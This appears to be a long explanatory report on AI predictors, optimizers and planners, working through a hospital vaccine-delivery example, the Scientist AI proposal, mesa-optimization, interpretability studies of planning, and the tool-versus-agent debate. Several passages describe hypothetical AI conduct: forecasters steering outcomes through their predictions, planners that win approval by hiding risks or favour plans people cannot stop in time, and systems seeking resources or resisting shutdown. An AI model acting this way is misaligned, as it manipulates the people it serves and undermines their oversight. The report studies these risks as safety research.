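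Basic language-model training seems safe in the same way, because the text to be predicted already exists. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, an online essay, disputes this for models whose outputs end up in later training data. Suppose a model produces an unusually clear explanation of a formula. Users learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. Whatever computation produced the explanation now predicts the training text better, so training strengthens it. The essay argues that this can happen without reinforcement learning or any wish on the model's part, and that a tighter loop between output and training data strengthens the effect. The incentive is the same as in the bank example, but spread over several generations of models.

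### The Scientist AI proposal

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for a predictor without this incentive. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, many of them at the research organisation LawZero, call their design the Scientist AI. They worry about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A model might acquire it by imitating people, who have goals, or by being rewarded for pleasing its evaluators. Their Predictor is supposed to model agents, including deceitful ones, without becoming one. They call it disinterested because its training gives it no reason to prefer some outcomes of its predictions over others.

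The first step is to separate claims from facts in the training data. Software turns each source into statements that are either true or false. Direct measurements, results of computations and proofs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something. For example, the data would include the statement that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but not the claim itself as a fact. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it would become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which is either true or false.

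An ordinary language model learns what people tend to write, so it answers a question as someone would be likely to answer it. The Predictor is supposed to distinguish whether a source would make a claim from whether the claim is true. To teach it the difference, its designers would have it consider the truth of each claim as one possible explanation of why someone made it.

The second step is to train the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from starting with prior beliefs and updating them on the data. The paper writes this as Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the dataset of n statements. Suppose the hospital's ferry is on time with probability 0.60. The company's website announces "on time" before 99 per cent of punctual crossings, but also before 70 per cent of late ones. Given that announcement, the probability of a punctual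 crossing is

(0.60 × 0.99) / (0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.70) ≈ 0.68

A system that treats the website's claim as something the company said raises the probability only from 0.60 to 0.68, whereas one that took the claim as a fact would put it at 1.

Nobody can compute such a posterior exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network called Q approximates it. Q can answer a question directly, or it can work with a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might bear on the question. Q then estimates how likely those statements are and averages over them. Bengio and colleagues call Q honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model it is, not on what the answers might achieve, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

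The third step, consequence-invariant training, deals with the bank problem. The developers may penalise the Predictor for departing from the posterior, but never for what happens after it publishes a forecast. This also rules out less obvious kinds of feedback, such as saving several versions during training and keeping the one whose forecasts later came true. The Predictor treats its own published forecasts as imposed actions, so it can estimate both P(run | do(publish 0.95)) and P(run | do(publish 0.10)). Nothing in its training scores one of those futures above the other.

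The paper also defines the idea mathematically. It considers every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and requires the training to treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true. A predictor with a hidden aim of bringing the marker to +5 would favour "right" when the marker is below +5 and "left" when it is above. Its mirror image would bring the marker to −5. A consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image answers in mirror-image positions, so it cannot steer the marker to either +5 or −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition therefore does not prevent steering towards an outcome that has no equally likely counterpart. The paper also notes that outsiders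 would find it hard to test whether a training process meets the requirement.

### The guardrail and the scaffold

A Predictor with no preferences still has to publish one forecast about the bank, and someone has to decide which. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the scaffold, which looks for a forecast that would still be accurate after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here y is the event and x is the context. If several forecasts qualify, as 0.95 and 0.10 do, the scaffold chooses by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, it would publish 0.10. If no forecast qualifies, it can publish the one that comes closest to qualifying.

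A guardrail checks each answer before the system releases it. The designers first name a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it gives no answer. The guardrail compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a set threshold α or more, the system withholds it. Suppose H is the bank run, which has probability 0.10 if the system gives no answer. Publishing a forecast of 0.95 would change the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, and raise the log-odds by about 5.1. Publishing 0.10 would not raise them.

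This assumes that refusing to answer is the cautious choice. It may not be at the hospital, where a refusal could mean that the vaccines stay in the refrigerator. The paper acknowledges that such settings need a separate analysis.

The scaffold can also include goals, tools and even an untrusted model that proposes actions, while the Predictor blocks the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. They want any agency to be in code that people can read and audit, rather than in a neural network's weights. They leave open how safe such a system would be. That question matters for the dispute over systems that write plans for others to carry out.

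### What the safety bound shows

If training ran long enough for Q to match the posterior, the Predictor would be as safe as the posterior behind its guardrail. Real training stops earlier and leaves errors. Theorem 5.26 of the paper concerns the chance that those errors make the Predictor dangerous, meaning that even with its guardrail it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers have set. The theorem states that at every step of training,

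P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The paper defines R and C by sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are still random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share in any band. If one in a billion predictors in each band were dangerous before training, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

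The proof takes a few lines because the theorem assumes most of what it needs, including that a limit C exists. The theorem's bound is useful only if C × R is small, and nobody has calculated either number for a real system. The paper argues that C should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so any increase in the dangerous share would have to be accidental.

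The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes each of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But much of the dispute will be about independence, because errors in a trained network often have a common cause. For example, underestimating how much flattery harms vulnerable people could alone lead a Predictor to make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions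 that barely affect the training error.

The theorem covers only harm that arises from hidden aims or coordinated errors in the Predictor itself. It excludes misuse of an honest Predictor and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so it gives no protection against hazards that the data never revealed. The paper also leaves out malicious inputs, deliberately slanted data and interactions between Predictors. It must assume separately that many releases that each pass the guardrail are not harmful in combination.

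### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that any capable system with a lasting goal, even accurate prediction, will come to seek resources and resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues reply that their Predictor is trained on a fixed dataset, so changing the world cannot improve its score. If people later record the effects of its forecasts, those records can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. This answers the bank example within a single run. It is a weaker answer to the worry about successive generations of models, because developers and customers also choose among models. A company that kept whichever design had produced the most successful forecasts in use would again be rewarding influence, even if every run followed the rules.

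Another objection is that a useful system has to run experiments, look things up and use tools, so a predictor that does none of this could not compete with agents. The paper answers that the scaffold can do these things and pass the results to the Predictor as information. It adds that the argument no longer applies if developers train the Predictor on the results of its own interactions. This is a significant limitation, because such training is a common way to make models better at long tasks.

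A capable network might also contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". In the proposed design, the Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language, the Predictor assigns a probability to each, and training penalises reasons that don't fit together. The paper describes this as only a partial solution, because some knowledge inside a network may have no verbal form.

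They also address the doubt that a Predictor might never learn to tell "people say the treatment works" from "the treatment works" in subjects where it has seen hardly any direct facts, since most text outside science and mathematics consists of claims. They expect it to learn the difference because one underlying fact can explain many separate claims, and they suggest testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about the claim or the fact.

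Nobody had built the complete system when the paper appeared in July 2026. The paper specifies what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but gives no finished algorithm for it and reports no experiments. It cites 2022 work on learning a posterior over causal structures as an early implementation, but this is a small part of the design. It proposes testing the safety argument by training many predictors, grouping them by training error and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that they are rare there, but finding none would not prove it.

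## Selecting: ranking options by their consequences

The forecaster's probabilities do not tell the hospital which vehicle to send. To choose, the ranker needs a standard that weighs punctuality against money. Let V be what an on-time delivery is worth to the hospital, in the same units as the cost. A common standard is expected value, which multiplies V by the probability of success and subtracts the cost:

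score = P(on time) × V − cost

| Option | Score if V = 1,000 | Score if V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 900 − 300 = 600 | 9,000 − 300 = 8,700 |
| Ferry | 600 − 100 = 500 | 6,000 − 100 = 5,900 |
| Helicopter | 990 − 900 = 90 | 9,900 − 900 = 9,000 |

The predictions are the same in both columns, but the van ranks first when V is 1,000 and the helicopter ranks first when V is 10,000. The helicopter costs 600 more than the van and adds 0.09 to the probability, so it is worth the extra money only if 0.09 × V exceeds 600, or V is above about 6,667. The ferry ranks above the van if V is below about 667, and no vehicle is worth its fare if V is below about 167.

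A single number leaves a lot out. For example, the formula treats a late delivery as worthless. Suppose the vaccines are worth 10,000 if they arrive on time and 4,000 if they arrive the next morning. The van then scores 9,000 + 400 − 300 = 9,100 and the helicopter scores 9,900 + 40 − 900 = 9,040, so the van now ranks first.

The ranker also can't choose an option it wasn't given. The table omits sending the van with the helicopter as a backup, which would score about 607 at the lower V and 9,420 at the higher one, more than any listed option in each case.

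### Whose standard it is

If a manager types V into a box, the ranker applies the manager's standard. Few managers have assigned a value to a vaccine delivery, but their choices imply one. Someone who books the helicopter when the van is available values the delivery at more than 6,667, at least if the formula describes what they care about. A manager who has already decided on the helicopter can also type 7,000 to make the ranker recommend it.

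If the software company has fixed V at 5,000, every hospital gets recommendations based on that value, including hospitals where a late delivery would be a disaster. The staff see only the recommendation, "van", but an auditor can at least find the number in the code and object to it.

Training can produce a standard that nobody wrote down. If developers train a neural network to imitate ten years of bookings in which the staff nearly always sent the van, the network will recommend the van too. It will act as if V were between 667 and 6,667, though it may not contain any such number.

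*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms for such cases. The base objective is the standard the training process uses to judge the network. If the network itself ranks options, its mesa-objective is the standard it uses to rank them. The behavioural objective is the objective an observer would infer from the network's behaviour.

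The objective a program learns can differ from the one its developers reward. In one of their examples, developers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. A program that had learned to reach red things would have earned the same rewards. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it might navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. Testing it on more mazes with red doors would not reveal the problem.

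### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The ranker qualifies, although it has only three options to search. So does the process that trains a neural network, because it searches through possible values of the network's parameters. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

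On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its effects or whether it acts. The ranker is an optimizer even if nobody reads its screen. A dispatcher that books whatever a clerk types and the thermostat on the vaccine refrigerator are not optimizers, because they act without comparing options.

The definition is meant to pick out systems that might push towards one consistent but unsafe objective, even in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search makes this likely, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They also admit that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to say whether a particular network is one.

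### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this definition leaves out systems that steer towards an outcome without searching, and proposed splitting optimization into selection and control.

A selection process can construct any of its options, get a score for it and then try another. A typical example is a program that proposes settings for a neural network, measures how well each performs, and continues until it finds a good one. Trying a bad option doesn't make the others worse, and it does no harm because only the final choice counts.

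A control process can follow only one path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and can adjust its course. It can't try turning left, see that it misses, and go back to the launcher to try turning right. Every turn affects where it can go next, and it gets full feedback on only one outcome, too late to use that feedback.

A controller's performance is also harder to measure than a ranker's. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. This is simple for the ranker, because all the options and their scores are available. At V = 1,000, it picks an option worth 600, while a random pick would be worth 397 on average. For the missile, someone has to decide which other paths it could have flown, what an unguided missile would have done, and perhaps even what the missile's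 goal is.

Demski considers several cases. A bottle cap can't sense or adjust anything. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, because it achieves a great deal with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may have a simple world model that tracks its target, but it probably steers by a formula instead of comparing possible courses. If so, it has a world model and an objective but isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

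A chess program is a controller in the game, because it can't take a move back, but it chooses each move as a selector, by trying out many moves in its world model and scoring them. Demski writes that using selection this way is the best way anyone knows to build a powerful controller, and that such a system is clearly "agent-like", but thinks that systems become agent-like somewhere before this stage.

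A dispatcher with a ranker inside it has the same structure as the chess program. If the bridge has closed but the world model still gives the van a probability of 0.90, the ranker may select perfectly while the vaccines are stuck in traffic. Demski compares the difference between good selection and good control to the difference between a map and the territory.

Engineers also often combine selection and control by using search to design a controller, such as a robot's network trained in a simulation. A good search program must itself control how it uses computing time, because it can't recover the time it uses to try each option.

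Demski tries out several ways of making the distinction exact and finds problems with all of them:

- Selectors might be systems that get perfect feedback on every option. But the usual method of training neural networks works with noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- Selectors might be systems whose choices don't affect later choices. But a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds doesn't change the machines by playing them. Demski still calls this control, because every pull wins or loses real money.
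- Selectors might be systems for which only the final result matters, while controllers have to do well all along. Demski likes this version best, but evolution is a selection process that runs continuously and has no final result.

The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system, and Demski admits to being "probably still somewhat confused" about them. Even so, the distinction is useful because it shows that a system without internal search isn't necessarily weak, since evolution or training may have produced a very good controller that never compares options. Whether a strong selector is dangerous without a controller is a separate dispute.

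### Search and learned shortcuts

The hospital could replace its ranker with a short list: no vehicle if V is below 167, the ferry up to 667, the van up to 6,667, and the helicopter above that. A program that looks V up in this list always gives the same recommendation as the ranker. But it never scores or compares the vehicles, so it is not an optimizer by the definition above.

Like a recalled plan, the list fails when something changes. If the van's price rises from 300 to 800, the list still recommends the van at V = 5,000. The ranker recalculates, gets 3,700 for the van and 4,050 for the helicopter, and recommends the helicopter.

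*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an online essay written at the company Conjecture, calls the ranker's method direct optimization and the list's method amortised optimization. To amortise a cost is to spread it over time. Here, someone does the hard work of finding good answers in advance, so each later use takes little work. Most neural networks work this way. During training they learn a function from problems to good answers, and afterwards they only compute it.

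With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best option by its standard, while an amortised optimizer would only get better at producing the kind of answer in its training data. The essay argues that they therefore pose different risks. A direct optimizer can suddenly do something unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its standard. An amortised optimizer should mostly stay close to its past behaviour, so its safety also depends on the choice of training examples.

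Many systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, searches through possible moves, using a trained network to guide which moves it examines and to estimate who is winning. It therefore doesn't have to follow every line of play to the end of the game.

A network trained to produce shortcuts might also learn to search internally. Hubinger and colleagues gave a simple model of when this would pay. Suppose the training process has a total amount of effort P to spend, and the network will face N situations that each need a different response. Let x be the amount of searching the network does in each situation, and f(x) the training effort it takes to produce a network that can search that much. The optimization applied to each situation is then

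(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training effort that isn't used to learn search goes into tuning shortcuts and has to be spread across all N situations, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. If each unit of search takes ten units of training effort to learn, adding one means that the network loses 10/N units of tuning in each situation and gains one unit of search. Search is therefore worth learning once there are more than ten situations. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also guessed that a network trained to play chess well, without any search built in, would plausibly have to learn something like search.

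The Conjecture essay was more doubtful, because most current networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers and can't loop back, which makes a long search difficult. But it acknowledged that a language model could search over many passes, since the model reads what it has already written.

### Looking inside a chess network

Researchers have since looked for this kind of search directly. As a network computes its output, it produces many intermediate values, called activations. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to read something from these values, such as a future move. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network might not be using it. To find out, researchers change some activations and see whether the output changes.

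In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a conventional search, but they studied only the 15-layer network, which processes the board once to propose a move.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed the ones that Leela got wrong and the ones that a weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for the latter. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives away a knight, which makes sense only if White has foreseen that Black's pawn must take it and that White's rook can then deliver checkmate.

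Leela has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while copying in the activations for one square from the altered version. The effect was unusually large for the square where the third move would land. At layer 10, it was equivalent on average to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, the equivalent fall was from 50 to about 37 per cent.

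They also found a single value, out of about 1.5 million such values in the network, that controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this value to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

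This is good evidence that Leela's choice of a first move depends on a move it has not yet made. In this report's terms, the network simulates. This isn't evidence that the network selects by simulating, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line and did not test whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. This is closer to search, but a network could represent two lines of play without scoring one against the other.

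### Routes in a box-pushing game

The evidence for selection is better in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in world model. They count the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

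For each square, their probes read off which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before starting, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

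The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 400 levels with a short route and a long route, 200 for the player and 200 for a box. The network normally chose the short route. They altered its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never used" and the start of the long route as "go this way". The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

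| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network clearly forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a route led into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a better one.

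Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found some of the mechanisms behind this in a network of the same design. The network stores its routes in separate parts of its memory for up, down, left and right. It extends each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The values that do this encode how each push changes a box's position, so they amount to a small part of the function γ of classical planning. At a wall, the network produces negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route develop. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

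Unlike the chess results, this shows options competing and one winning. Taufeeque and colleagues also checked that the network depends on these parts of its memory. Repeatedly erasing the contents of those parts reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other parts. They then used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the values that extend routes.

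### Rhymes in language models

A rhyme is a good test of whether a language model prepares for a word well before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity that represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added activity for "green", the model ended the line with "green", although that doesn't rhyme.

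Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model plans only if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. They therefore treat the change in the earlier words, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", as essential evidence. Predicting a model's later words from its activations is not enough, because a probe could also predict the later outputs of a program that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that program plans nothing.

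They found a small example of this in the Qwen-3 family of models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" because the next noun is "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the activity for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

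Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time. But the rest of that line did not lead up to the new sound any better than the original words had.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) went further in *What's the plan?*, calling this kind of planning universal after testing 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one sound and first lines ending in another, then added that difference to a model's activations at a single point in the text. One model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when pushed towards a different sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

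*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Ma and Rui changed models' activations at the last word of a poem's first line and, separately, at the line break after it. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But changing the activations there redirected the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, changes at the line break had almost no effect, and only changes at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme.

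A change at the rhyming word is much like giving the model a different first line. If the rhyme then changes, the model has used the first line, but it could have done so only when it chose the final word, without planning. Maar and colleagues used whichever position gave the largest effect, so this may explain some of their results. They also ran a test that avoids the problem. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model finish the line again. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the remaining words had made that sound more likely. A subject shared by the two lines might account for some of this.

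A failed intervention is not strong evidence against planning. Ma and Rui changed the components that carry information to the line break in Gemma. Changing any one of them had no measurable effect, but changing five together redirected 46 per cent of the rhymes. They used only five pairs of prompts for this, so the exact figures are uncertain.

All these experiments concern plans that never appear in the text. The models tested are also small compared with the leading ones, which can write out and compare their options before answering.

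### Finding the winning move and playing another

Researchers who find look-ahead in a network can't assume that it decides the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network favoured the winning move partway through and then switched to a worse one. Nearly half of these puzzles could have ended in checkmate.

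The network's look-ahead had worked on these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them, they got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network preferred.

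The problem seems to be in how the network ranks moves. Its last layers increasingly favour safe play, and 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

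The network was trained to match the moves that Leela's full search would choose, not to prefer safety over winning. On the forgotten puzzles, that search gives the winning move 93 per cent of the weight on average. Sandmann and colleagues think that caution was sensible in the network's training positions and carried over to positions where it is a mistake. Given enough time, Leela's full search can correct the mistake because it follows the competing lines and compares where they lead.

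## The argument over systems that write plans but do not carry them out

The hospital's ranker recommends a vehicle, and the staff do the booking. Some researchers have proposed building very capable AI systems that work the same way. Such a system could find a good plan for almost any task, but people would read the plan and decide whether to follow it. Critics think this would be nearly as dangerous as letting the system carry out the plan itself.

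### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for such systems in a critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the argument. Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, each of which first calculates which action would score highest on some objective, given its data. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool displays it along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options.

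Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Tricking the driver into taking a route wouldn't raise its score, because the score doesn't depend on whether anyone takes it.

By this definition the ranker is a tool, and connecting it to the dispatcher would create an agent without changing the ranking code. Karnofsky saw this as an opportunity, because if programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution and have the program explain its result. He thought that nearly all existing software allowed this, and that tools should therefore be the "default picture" of how an AI with general abilities would work.

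Critics had already objected that a planner may need more data, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed and could recommend that people collect more. Critics also objected that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, and that the remedy was therefore security measures to stop them.

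According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), Yudkowsky replied that tool AI was not simple to build and was not obviously how AI would or should develop. Part of the difficulty is displaying the result. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read, so a useful tool needs a standard for picking a short explanation. If the standard is how the explanation will change the user's beliefs, the program is selecting ways to influence the user. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software acts without user approval, such as the program that adjusts the fuel mixture in a car.

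Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, gave an example of a bad standard for judging summaries of plans. If a summary counts as good when people in the future would agree that it was good, a plan to lobotomise everyone could rank first under the summary "cure all humans", because nobody would be able to disagree. People can't catch this by comparing summaries, since they don't know what the summaries leave out.

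### The pressure to remove the reader

People may turn tools into agents even if tools are safer. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would be cheaper and faster. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, so a car that drives there is better than a map. A person who has to approve every decision also limits the speed of the whole process. If approval takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half of the delay in a high-speed trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

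The pressure to remove human approval grows as the planning program improves. Suppose a hospital's planner takes 50 minutes to compute a plan and a manager takes 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the manager shortens the process from 60 minutes to 50. If a better planner needs only one minute, removing the manager shortens the process from 11 minutes to one.

The person may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. From around 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from exploiting the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the switch to agents, but expected the pressure for it to continue.

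Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run can learn more than one that takes whatever it receives. And an agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

That last step concerns performance rather than safety, since an agent may act when its operators don't want it to. Many of Gwern's examples are also choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to process in detail. A tool can make those choices too, because they change nothing outside the program. An agent's real advantage is that it can gather new information, for instance by running an experiment. Karnofsky's tool could ask a person to run the experiment, but that takes longer, so this part of the argument about intelligence is again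 about speed.

### By what criterion?

In an online conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagined a system that makes much better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select the plans people see. He added that if the system designs microscopic machines and outputs the DNA for making them, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the DNA sequence goes straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

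The criterion matters even at the hospital. Suppose the planner can show the manager only one of three proposals, and no vehicle leaves if the manager rejects it.

| Proposal | On time if followed | Manager approves | On time if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter, with its full cost | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| Van, without mentioning the risk of delay | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Ferry, described as a bargain | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.594 |

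The last column is the product of the other two. A planner that selects plans by what would happen if the manager followed them proposes the helicopter, and it gains nothing by hiding the cost. If it selects for approval, it proposes the ferry. If it selects by what will happen once the manager has seen the proposal, it proposes the van and does not mention the risk.

Karnofsky had the helicopter planner in mind. But developers often reward a model when people rate its output highly, which could produce the ferry planner. Ngo anticipated this answer during the conversation, saying that feedback on plans may teach a system to make plans that get good feedback rather than plans that are good. Armstrong had described how a more powerful system with the van planner's standard could favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late, because a plan that people abandon halfway achieves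 nothing.

Yudkowsky then asked Ngo to suppose that the designers had avoided all this and got exactly the planner they wanted. Its plans would still lead to high-scoring outcomes when people followed them. Yudkowsky calls choosing outputs by where they lead "consequentialism", and compared a planner without it to "nonwet water". To show that this doesn't require a mind, Yudkowsky described a broken time machine that always produces whatever output will result in more paperclips. If killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, it may produce an output that kills them, although it doesn't want anything. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger comes from a strong search, however the search works.

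This shows that any good planner steers towards an outcome, but not that the outcome is bad. The helicopter planner, for example, steers towards delivering vaccines on time. The conclusion that steering leads to disaster also requires claims about what good plans are like, whether readers can spot the bad ones, and what sort of system could find them.

### Planning for situations that aren't real

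Ngo next suggested a planner that takes a goal and a description of a situation, which could be imaginary, and outputs a plan that would reach the goal from that situation. Such a planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the situation it is actually in. If someone asks it about an invented hospital, for example, the real person reading the answer is not part of the problem it solves.

Yudkowsky agreed that one could coherently describe such a system and that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". One worry was that training might not produce it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people care about many other things, and a system trained on imaginary situations could likewise end up caring about real ones. A plan that would harm its readers in the imaginary situation might also harm its real readers. Someone could also give the planner a description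 of the real world, and it would then plan for the real world without any change to its internal workings.

The moderator, Nate Soares, expected some readers to object that the planner would only describe plans, whereas an agent would execute them. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being an agent, meaning that somebody could add one line of code to run whatever the planner outputs.

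The hospital could add that line by connecting its ranker to its dispatcher. This possibility is a good reason to doubt that a planner will stay a planner, and it supports Gwern's prediction. It is a weaker reason to think the planner is dangerous before anyone adds the line, because until then any harm has to come through plans that people read and choose to follow.

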